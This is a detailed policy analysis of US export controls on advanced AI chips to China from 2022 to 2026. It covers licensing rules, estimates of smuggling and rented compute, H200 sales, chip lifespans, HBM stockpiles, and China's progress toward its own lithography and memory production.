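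Many of the AI chips that TSMC makes never pass through the United States. US export controls still cover them under the foreign direct product rule, which applies to goods made abroad with certain American technology or tools. Advanced chip factories depend on such tools, so the controls apply to the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia and for Chinese designers.

### From October 2022 to the Diffusion Rule

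BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the October 2022 rule, which covered advanced chips as well as goods for Chinese supercomputers and chip factories. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if its arithmetic and its links to other chips were both fast. Nvidia slowed the links on the H100 and sold the modified chip to China as the H800. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it.

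The October 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test and relied on total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000, far above the main limit of 4,800. A second test, performance per square millimeter of silicon, covered small chips that buyers could combine. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of about 2,400 and passed both tests. Neither test limited memory speed, the H20's main strength.

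In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes as critical for AI applications. The rule covered memory sold separately, which Huawei needs for its own chips, but still allowed sales of the H20 with its memory attached. It also tightened the controls on chip-making tools, which affect how many chips China can make in later years.

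A lot of compute reached China through foundry services. IFP reports that Huawei obtained more than two million advanced dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing) made by TSMC, in violation of the controls. An Ascend 910C contains two dies, so two million would be enough for a million chips, or up to 0.77 million H100e. Some of the dies were probably defective or went into weaker chips. Even so, these dies may have given China about as much compute as all the smuggled finished chips. In January 2025 BIS told foundries to presume that an advanced chip is meant for a data center, and therefore needs a license, unless the designer or packager meets certain conditions.

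That same month, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, set up licensing for advanced chips worldwide. According to TechRepublic's *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs*, 18 allies could buy without limit, while in most other countries, buyers without special status shared a cap of about 50,000 advanced chips per country. A country could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington.

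The quotas would have limited the data centers in Southeast Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies. The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes. That is nearly three times a country's basic quota.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA 2025), whose members sell chips, objected that the rule restricted "a vast array of mainstream computing products" whatever their use. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic, whose Chinese competitors would have lost compute under the rule, called it essential to competing with China and asked the government to strengthen it. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but the replacement took 18 months.

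### The H20 and H200 reversals

By April 2025 China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s. That month the US government began requiring a license for them, which stopped sales. It lifted the restriction in July, but sales did not resume because the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports.

In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the H200, which has better memory than the H100. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. For each product, the rule caps a seller's shipments to China and Macau at half of its shipments to American users. It also requires buyers to screen their remote users and bars exports that would take foundry capacity away from chips for American customers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the US government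 also takes what amounts to a 25% export fee.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of its 2026 financial reporting, then told investors on November 17 that it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s, far fewer than the 600,000 that Reuters reported waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. Unless the Reuters figure is wrong, Nvidia must have sold most of those chips in other quarters or not yet booked the sales.

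### The rule of November 2026

Before November 2026, Chinese companies needed a license to obtain advanced chips, even for their foreign subsidiaries, but they could generally rent the same chips from foreign data centers owned by someone else. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates that license requirement to November 2023, and BIS (2026) confirmed in May that it still applied.

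BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closes this gap. It was released on November 16 and has been in force since November 19. It has two main parts, which press reports sometimes treat as one.

The first applies worldwide. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a foreign data center, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a license if they know the data center will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau, or another country under a US arms embargo. A data center that starts serving such customers later needs a license then. Data centers that already served them when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

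According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in one data center or a group of linked ones. That is only about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 would take about five months on that many chips. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in online shops.

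The second part requires a license for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. They are still subject to the worldwide part, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would need a license to give a Chinese developer a large cluster. The rule also gives foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption about advanced chips and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

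How much rented capacity China loses will depend on who gets a license. BIS promises case-by-case review of applications from data centers that serve Chinese firms and has stated no presumption of denial. The Commerce Department may also be reluctant to enforce the rule. BIS stated in a press release (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted publication "to the bitter end."

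The rule also leaves a gap inside the United States because it applies only to exports and transfers abroad. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in America and use them from China.

In early November, before the rule came out, Nvidia had already begun requiring that at least 51% of its partners' rental business be with non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). After the rule came out, Nanos and colleagues write, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related projects on hold.

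Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned days before the rule over a scandal involving a woman who had worked at Megaspeed, but he was back by early December. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China illegally. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws.

### How many chips smugglers brought in

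Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

The estimate combines two methods. One starts with indictments and press investigations, which together cover almost 300,000 H100e of chips allegedly diverted from legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of all diversion is publicly known, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing 300,000 by a quarter gives 1.2 million, but Epoch AI's median is lower, at 530,000, because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China.

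The other method starts from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then adds an allowance for chips that don't pass through sellers journalists could find. This gives an estimate of 700,000.

The agreement between the two methods only modestly supports the result. About 90% of the alleged diversion comes from two cases, an indictment of Supermicro employees and Bloomberg's report that tens of thousands of chips seemed to be missing from Megaspeed's data centers. No court had established the full amount in either case when Epoch AI published its estimate. Epoch AI also averages random draws from the two methods, which narrows the final range. That would be justified if the two methods' errors were independent, but both rely on much of the same journalism,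 and some cases appear in both. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published range.

Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower. Grunewald and Fist of CNAS estimated smuggling in 2024, and ChinaTalk used their result to estimate the total through 2025.

| Period | Estimate | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 |
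| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| Through 2025 | ChinaTalk | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Through 2025 | Epoch AI | 466,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that a larger share of the chips were recent models. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took the number of sellers and their sales volumes largely from CNAS, so an error in the CNAS estimate would affect all three.

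Smuggling continued even when China could buy H20s legally, probably because smuggled chips provided more computing power per dollar. Chinese buyers paid almost $18 billion for H20s with a combined 220,000 H100e, or about $82,000 per H100e. The *Financial Times* found that over $1 billion of restricted chips, mostly Nvidia's newer B200s, reached China between April and July 2025. By Epoch AI's conversion, those buyers paid only about $23,000 per H100e. Companies that needed fast arithmetic for training therefore had a strong reason to buy smuggled chips, though those that mainly wanted fast memory might still have preferred the H20.

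Smuggling may have grown in 2026. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in that year's public statistics. If all of it were AI servers bound for China, at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 620,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch AI's median for 2024 and 2025 combined. Some of it was probably ordinary servers, and SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its larger estimates. However, Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia B300s had surged to $2.8 million by November, which suggests that supply fell short of demand.

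### How much capacity Chinese firms rented

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk put at about 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025.

Bloomberg reported that Nvidia found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. If these had the same mix of models as the chips reported missing, they would amount to roughly 190,000 H100e. If Chinese customers had rented all of them, Megaspeed alone would have supplied almost a fifth of ChinaTalk's total.

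AsiaOne reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers used by Chinese AI companies while the Commerce Department delayed replacing the Diffusion Rule. Renting was generally legal, so these transactions were not necessarily violations. Morrison Foerster says that the November rule contains contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements.

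By ChinaTalk's estimate, smuggled and rented chips made up just over half of the compute available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025. Much of the rest also came through gaps in the rules, including the H20s and the Huawei chips made with TSMC's dies. China's compute in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how much it would have had under strict controls.

### What H200 sales would add

CNAS calculates that the H200 decision alone would let Chinese buyers purchase almost 900,000 of the chips, under a cap of half of American sales. IFP reports that they had ordered more than two million by January 2026, about as much compute as OpenAI has.

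The next table starts with the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates were in China at the end of 2025 and adds the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. It excludes any further smuggling and counts each H200 as one H100e. The reduction in the American time lead assumes that effective compute grows 12-fold a year.

| H200s delivered | Compute in China, end of 2026 | Reduction in the time lead | Most B200 compute forgone |
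|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 million H100e | none | none |
| 600,000 (waiting in Hong Kong) | 3.3 million | 1 month | 1.0 million H100e |
| 900,000 (under the cap) | 3.6 million | 1.4 months | 1.5 million |
| 2 million (reported orders) | 4.7 million | 2.7 months | 3.4 million |
| 3 million (no cap, larger orders) | 5.7 million | 3.6 months | 5.1 million |

Three million H200s would more than double China's compute but shorten the lead by less than four months, because a time lead depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio. The effect on real training could be larger, since Nvidia's software is better than Huawei's.

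The last column shows how much compute H200 sales to China could delay for American buyers. H200s and Nvidia's newer B200s use the same kind of memory. IFP calculates that if memory makers couldn't increase their output at all, every 100,000 H200s for China would delay about 75,000 B200s, which together have 1.7 times as much processing power as the H200s. Three million H200s could then delay 5.1 million H100e of B200s, more than a fifth of the compute Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026. That is an upper limit, because memory makers are expanding and Nvidia could use leftover parts. The January rule protects American customers' access to foundry capacity, but IFP's calculation is about a shortage of memory.

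Huang argued that competing abroad would help American companies hold back their Chinese rivals. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, since it earns revenue from every sale to China, but the argument has some force. A Chinese developer that buys Nvidia chips keeps writing software for them, and Huawei loses a customer whose money and bug reports would help it improve its products.

In 2026, though, Huawei couldn't make enough chips even for China, so an H200 sold there that year would mostly have added to Chinese compute without taking a sale from Huawei. Nvidia's argument would be stronger in a few years if Huawei could make enough chips to compete for every order. It also depends on Beijing letting Chinese companies choose, but Beijing blocked both the H20 and most H200 imports after Washington allowed them.

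### Comparing China with and without controls

Judging whether the export controls have worked requires an estimate of how much compute China would have had without them. China's compute has grown a great deal since 2022, but this doesn't mean that the controls failed, because compute has grown quickly worldwide. Nor does the large American lead prove that they worked, since American companies would have outspent Chinese ones anyway.

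Spending gives a rough estimate of how much the controls widened the American compute lead. Chinese companies reportedly spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. If that had always been the case, and both sides had got the same compute for their money, the American lead would have been about 4 to 1. The actual ratio was about 8 to 1, counting chips inside each country, so under these assumptions the controls doubled the lead. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, that doubling adds a little over three months to the American time lead.

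| Assumption about China without controls | Ratio without controls | Months added, chips inside China only | Months added, including chips rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese spending unchanged | 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Chinese spending twice as high | 2 | 6.7 | 4.7 |

The last column is lower because chips rented abroad reduce the actual ratio to about 5.3. By this calculation, the rentals that the November rule restricts saved Chinese developers about two months.

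The second row may be closer to the truth. Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s as soon as it seemed they might get them, so the controls had probably reduced their spending. Without the controls, Huawei could also have had TSMC make its chips, which might have narrowed the gap further. But spending could also have been lower without the controls, since part of it went to domestic chips that Beijing promoted in response. These estimates are too imprecise to show how many months the controls have added.

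A fair test for 2026 must also separate Washington's decisions from Beijing's. Beijing, not the American controls, is keeping the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong from being used in China. If they were already in use there, China would have about a fifth more compute by the end of the year.

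## Why chip controls take effect late

Export controls can stop a country from getting new chips, but the chips it already has keep working, so its developers can still train the same models right after a ban. They fall behind only as competitors add chips that the ban covers, and the gap can take a year or more to become obvious.

### The stock equation

A country's compute stock changes from one year to the next as follows:

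next year's stock = this year's stock − retired chips + legal purchases + domestic output + leaks

Chip controls limit how many chips a country can add to its stock, but they don't reduce the stock it already has. A chip ban reduces legal purchases, and better enforcement reduces leaks, which are chips that get in despite the controls, mostly through smuggling. Controls on memory and chip-making tools reduce domestic output.

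The faster the world's stock of computing power grows, the sooner a chip ban hurts. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales grow at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and one country has 15 of them. A year later the world has 250 units, and if the country has received no new chips, its 15 units are 6% of the total. After another year they are 2.4% of 625 units, even if none of the country's chips have failed.

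Domestic production and smuggling slow this decline considerably.

| What the country receives each year | Share after one year | Share after two years | Own stock after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 2.4% | 15 units |
| 4% of the world's new chips, from its own factories | 8.4% | 5.8% | 36 units |
| 7% of the world's new chips, from its own factories and smugglers | 10.2% | 8.3% | 52 units |

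In the last row, the country's stock more than triples while its share almost halves. Critics of the ban could cite the growth in stock, and supporters could cite the fall in share. Controls also reduce a country's share faster when the world's stock is growing faster. If the world's stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, a country that received nothing would still have 6.7% of it after two years.

China's figures for 2026 resemble the last row. It began the year with 1.8 million H100e in the country. Huawei should add 0.9 million, and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, about 0.1 million if it meets the sales target reported in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Licensed Nvidia chips add about 0.1 million, and smuggling would add another 0.5 million if it continued at its 2025 rate. The total would be 3.4 million H100e, nearly twice as much as a year earlier, not counting the H200s waiting in Hong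 Kong. But if the world's stock grew from 20 million to 50 million, China's share would fall from 9% to about 7%.

Rented chips are an exception to the delay. A company that rents loses access to the chips when the contract ends, so a ban on renting can take effect within months. The November 2026 rule gives foreign data centers until February 17, 2027, to get a license for their large Chinese customers. ChinaTalk estimates that chips abroad made up over a third of the compute available to Chinese firms at the end of 2025. Unlike a ban on sales, strict enforcement of the rule could therefore reduce their compute almost at once.

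### How chips lose their value

A chip can break, or it can become too expensive to run compared with newer ones (economic obsolescence). It can also keep working profitably while the frontier moves so far ahead that it no longer helps its owner compete (strategic obsolescence).

Chip failures have little effect on today's totals. Epoch AI thinks an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, and neither it nor ChinaTalk subtracts worn-out chips from its estimates. But chips more than three years old make up only about 6% of a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year, so even if every chip failed at three years, the world total would be only that much lower. A country under a complete ban would lose a larger share of its chips, since all of them would be aging. But by the third year, growth elsewhere would already have reduced its share of the world total from 15% to 1%.

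Most chips probably last longer than three years. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces the popular claim that they last "three years at most" to a tweet quoting an anonymous Google architect. Better data come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, over 95% of the graphics chips survived three years. After six years, survival ranged from over 60% to over 90%, depending on a chip's position. Newer chips draw more power, so they may not last as long. But in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

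These survival rates may not apply to smuggled chips. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters. Without repairs, 48% of the machines would still work after three years at the 2% rate, and only 16% at the 5% rate. Owners normally repair what breaks, but many of IBM's failures needed the vendor's help, which Nvidia doesn't provide for large clusters of smuggled chips. Failures also take working chips out of use. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) studied two and a half years of errors on an American system and projected that larger systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cope with such errors.

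Owners often replace chips that still work. According to *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) from CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton University, a chip's value approaches zero once its electricity and cooling cost more than its computing sells for. Better chips make this happen sooner by lowering the price of computing. Del Sozzo et al. found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their power use doubled only about every 15 years. At those rates, a four-year-old chip needs nearly six times as much electricity as a new one to do the same work.

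Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that competition from newer hardware makes chips obsolete after about three years, but cloud companies have kept them much longer. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* notes that Microsoft retired several types of Nvidia machine seven to nine years after the chips came out. Electricity costs little compared with what a chip earns. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip that draws one kilowatt costs 10 cents an hour to power, while DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for its H800s. Leaving aside cooling and maintenance, the rental price would have to fall 20-fold before running the chip lost money.

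Chips also stay worth using for longer in a country under export controls. An American company may scrap a working chip to free its power and space for a better one, but a Chinese company that can't buy the better one has no reason to. Its old chips can also get faster with new software, as analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) pointed out about Nvidia's five-year-old A100.

A chip ban mainly makes the target country's existing computing power strategically obsolete sooner. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. At that rate, the world's best cluster, if never expanded, will have 40% of the leader's performance after one year and 6% after three. The 20,000 A100s that DeepSeek reportedly bought before the controls tightened would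 have been a very large system in 2019. They are equivalent to about 6,300 H100s, or 0.4% of Colossus 2, though they can still run experiments and serve small models.

The median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years. By that measure, the H800, a version of the 2022 H100, would stop being used to train frontier models around 2026, three years after the United States banned its sale to China.

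### Stockpiling before a rule takes effect

Governments often spend months preparing a rule, and buyers who expect it stock up on chips. Imports fall sharply once the rule applies, which makes it look effective right away, while buyers are still using the chips they stored.

Chinese companies had a full year to buy the A800 and H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the October 2022 rule. ChinaTalk estimates that they bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the October 2023 rule stopped sales. Together, these chips are equivalent to about 155,000 H100s. They made up only 8% of the compute in China by the end of 2025, but Chinese companies trained some of their best-known models on these chips.

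The largest known stockpile is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). News of the coming restrictions leaked in July 2024, according to RAND. The US government announced them on December 2 and required full compliance by December 31. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Samsung alone sent China 11.4 million stacks of HBM, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Samsung had failed to win much business from Western AI chip designers, so it had memory to sell. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million stacks.

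An Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip in 2025, uses eight stacks. If a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, the 7 million stacks from that last month would be enough for 700,000 working Ascend 910Cs, or about 540,000 H100e. By Epoch AI's estimate, that is nearly as much compute as smugglers brought into China in finished chips through 2025.

Epoch AI puts the whole stockpile at over 10 million memory stacks, enough for one to two million Ascends, and expects it to run out in 2026. Its detailed calculation assumes that Huawei got 80% of 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. Huawei made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 Ascend 910Cs with eight. Allowing for packaging failures, these used 7.6 million stacks and left 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 to that number because memory smuggled in 2025 let Huawei save some of its stockpile, but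 it calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

The stockpile delayed much of the rule's effect by about two years. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, of which about 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. Without those chips, Huawei's output for the year would be around 0.5 million H100 equivalents instead of 0.9 million.

Chinese companies have stockpiled chip-making tools too. Patel and colleagues write that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American tool controls six months late or not at all, and that Chinese buyers use the gap to order years' worth of equipment. CXMT, China's largest maker of computer memory, stocked up in 2024 because it expected sanctions that never came. Stockpiled tools can delay the effect of controls much longer than stockpiled memory, because a factory uses up memory as it makes chips but can use the same tools for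 years.

### Judging controls before they have had time to work

Suppose a country gets no new chips while the leader's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, and algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year on both sides. The leader's effective compute then grows 8.75-fold a year. Each year of the ban adds ln(2.5) / ln(8.75) = 0.42 years, or about five months, to the country's lag. If the country still gets 7% of the world's new chips, as in the last row of the stock table, the ban adds only two months in the first year and one in the second. Estimates of a single model's lag can easily be off by a few months, so even a complete ban might not show up clearly in test scores for a year, and a ban that lets some chips through could take much longer.

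The success of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 was weak evidence that the controls had failed, since its H800s had been legal to buy until October 2023. Around the time of R1's release, Lennart Heim said in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that controls affect the long-term supply of chips and shouldn't be expected to immediately affect systems that needed only about 20,000. He thought the gap might widen again once training took millions of chips.

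That may well be right, but Heim gave no date. Without one, supporters of the controls can respond to every strong Chinese model by saying that the effect is still to come. A useful prediction includes a quantity, such as Huawei's output or China's share of compute, and a year in which to check it. Grunewald and Phenicie took a step toward this in *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (December 2023), which included questions for forecasters along with their judgment that China's chip industry faced a "formidable challenge."

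The table compares later predictions with the evidence from 2026. It includes a report by TrendForce, a market research firm, about Huawei's assessment of its memory supply.

| Source | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Heim, ChinaTalk, around the start of 2025 | The gap may widen when training takes millions of chips | No date, and training has probably not reached that scale |
| Heim, RAND, May 2025 | China will likely match American models in 2025 | Wrong: Chinese models trailed by six to eight months in 2026 |
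| Heim, RAND, May 2025 | China has enough HBM for "the next few years" | Too long: the stockpile should run out in 2026 |
| Huawei, according to TrendForce | Its stored HBM will cover a full year's production | Slightly too short: some was left for 2026 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | HBM will limit Chinese chip production by the end of 2025 | Mostly right |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Without more foreign HBM, Huawei will make under 1 million Ascends in 2026 | Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million, some with smuggled HBM |
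| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Chinese HBM will be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026 | About right: Epoch AI estimates 240,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | CXMT will likely be able to make HBM3E, a more advanced type, in 2026 | Right, but only in small quantities |

The memory shortage began roughly when expected. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei had raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to over $37,000 by September. That is about $74,000 per H100-equivalent of compute, compared with $16,000 per H100-equivalent for Nvidia's B300, which costs $40,000 per chip. The controls explain only part of the increase, because memory has become expensive everywhere. Epoch AI notes that even Nvidia is reducing the memory on its flagship chip for next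 year.

Patel and colleagues were wrong about Huawei's total output mainly because Huawei used slower, more ordinary memory in about half of its 2026 chips. They had considered this possibility but thought such memory unsuitable for leading models and large-scale services. Huawei designed those chips for reading prompts, where memory speed matters less. Only about 750,000 of the chips Epoch AI expects use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fewer than the predicted limit.

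The prediction about Chinese-made HBM is harder to judge, because Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips is a model estimate and because each of those chips needs less memory than the 910Cs that Patel and colleagues had in mind. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that in late November no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not said where its supply came from. Epoch AI's figure may therefore be too high, or some of the memory may be foreign.

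*China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* (The Information) reports that CXMT has begun making HBM3E in small quantities. But only 20% to 30% of its chips work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026).

The controls have slowed the growth of Huawei's chip output but haven't reversed it. Huawei is making nearly twice as many Ascends in 2026 as in 2025, although Patel and colleagues expected it to make fewer if no memory got through. The combined computing power of those chips has grown about 1.6-fold, while the world's new computing power has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so Huawei's share is still falling. Patel and colleagues estimated that with unlimited memory Huawei could have made over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Even if the true figure is only half that, the memory controls have kept it from making about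 a million chips this year.

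## How long it takes to build chip factories, memory supply and data centers

American controls on memory and chip-making tools hold back Chinese chip production only until China can make both itself. To supply good chips in large numbers, China needs lithography machines and other tools, factories, a process that turns out enough working chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaging, and software that developers can use. Work on these overlaps, so the slowest part determines how long it takes.

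| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Copying an EUV machine | Chinese prototype in early 2025, first chips hoped for by 2030 | At least 5 years after the prototype |
| Building a chip factory | TSMC in Taiwan, 2018–2020, and in Arizona, 2021–2024 | 2 to 3.5 years |
| Mastering a process | 7 nm chips from TSMC in 2018 and from China's SMIC in 2023 | 5 years behind |
| Making HBM | CXMT: founded in 2016, first memory in 2019, a little HBM in 2026 | 10 years |
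| Packaging stacked processors | Huawei: phone chip in 2026, AI chip planned for 2030 | 4 years |
| Maturing the software | Nvidia's CUDA from 2007, Huawei's CANN from 2018 | 11-year head start |
| Building a data center | Colossus 2 in Memphis, Horinger in Inner Mongolia | 8 to 20 months |

(Names such as 7 nm and 5 nm label generations of manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean denser chips.)

TSMC broke ground on its 5 nm factory in southern Taiwan in January 2018 and was producing chips there in the first half of 2020. Its first Arizona factory took longer, from April 2021 to late 2024, although TSMC already knew how to make the chips. CXMT produced its first memory chips about three years after its founding, so factory construction is probably not what holds China back. Lack of money probably isn't either. China spent a record $49.5 billion on chip-making equipment in 2024 and should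 remain the largest buyer through 2027, according to Tom's Hardware, but it can't buy EUV machines.

### Why EUV machines are hard to copy

A lithography machine uses light to project a chip's pattern onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by turning tens of thousands of drops of molten tin into plasma every second. An ASML EUV machine has about 100,000 parts from some 5,000 suppliers, so a country that wants to copy it also has to copy much of its supply network.

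China is trying to build its own EUV lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year, which produced EUV light but hadn't yet printed a pattern on a wafer. More than 3,000 researchers work on the program. Asia Times cites Chinese media reports that the Harbin Institute of Technology is responsible for the light source, the Changchun Institute of Optics for the optics, and the toolmaker SMEE for putting the machine together. According to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*, the program salvages parts from older machines and buys others through middlemen. Those parts can be enough for a prototype but hardly for the many machines a large factory needs. Zuhair, summarizing the Reuters investigation, says the first chips are expected in 2030.

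In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source that it says uses 90% Chinese parts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) estimates that mass production is three to five years away. ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018 (HardverFokusz.hu, *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be*, 2026). If light output limits a machine's speed, a 15-watt source needs about 17 times as long for each wafer as a 250-watt one. Langdao's source runs on a 1,000-watt laser, so at the same efficiency a 250-watt source would need a laser of about 17,000 watts. Langdao's source can also run for only 100 hours without a break.

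*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a commercially useful EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, who works on EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that Beijing publicizes prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. The low power of Langdao's light source supports their doubts, but Langdao was founded only in 2024, and the Shenzhen machine may be further along. A reasonable estimate is that China will have a production machine between about 2030 and the late 2030s.

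### Printing fine patterns without EUV

SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes chips for Huawei with immersion DUV machines, which keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A single exposure prints lines about 40 nanometers wide, too coarse for the densest layers of a modern AI chip. SMIC can expose the same layer several times, shifting the pattern slightly so that new lines fall between the old ones.

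Huawei has also filed patents on self-aligned quadruple patterning, according to Fortune (2026). In this method, the factory prints a row of lines once, coats their sides with a thin film, and removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls for each one. Repeating the coating and removal gives four lines for each one printed.

Both methods reduce output. A machine that exposes a layer three times can handle only a third as many wafers for that layer. Extra steps also ruin chips. If a process needs 50 more steps and each ruins 0.5% of the chips, together they ruin 22%. In July 2025 Epoch AI cited reports that SMIC's yield (the share of its chips that work) was below 50% at 7 nm, compared with 90% for TSMC.

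Defects reduce the yield of large chips most, because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain one. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimeters work, but at the same defect density only 12% of 800-square-millimeter chips would. The same calculation gives 18% for the 665-square-millimeter dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, many of which TSMC reportedly made, and 35% for the 400-square-millimeter dies in Huawei's 2026 chips. The smaller dies would give Huawei about twice as much working silicon from each wafer.

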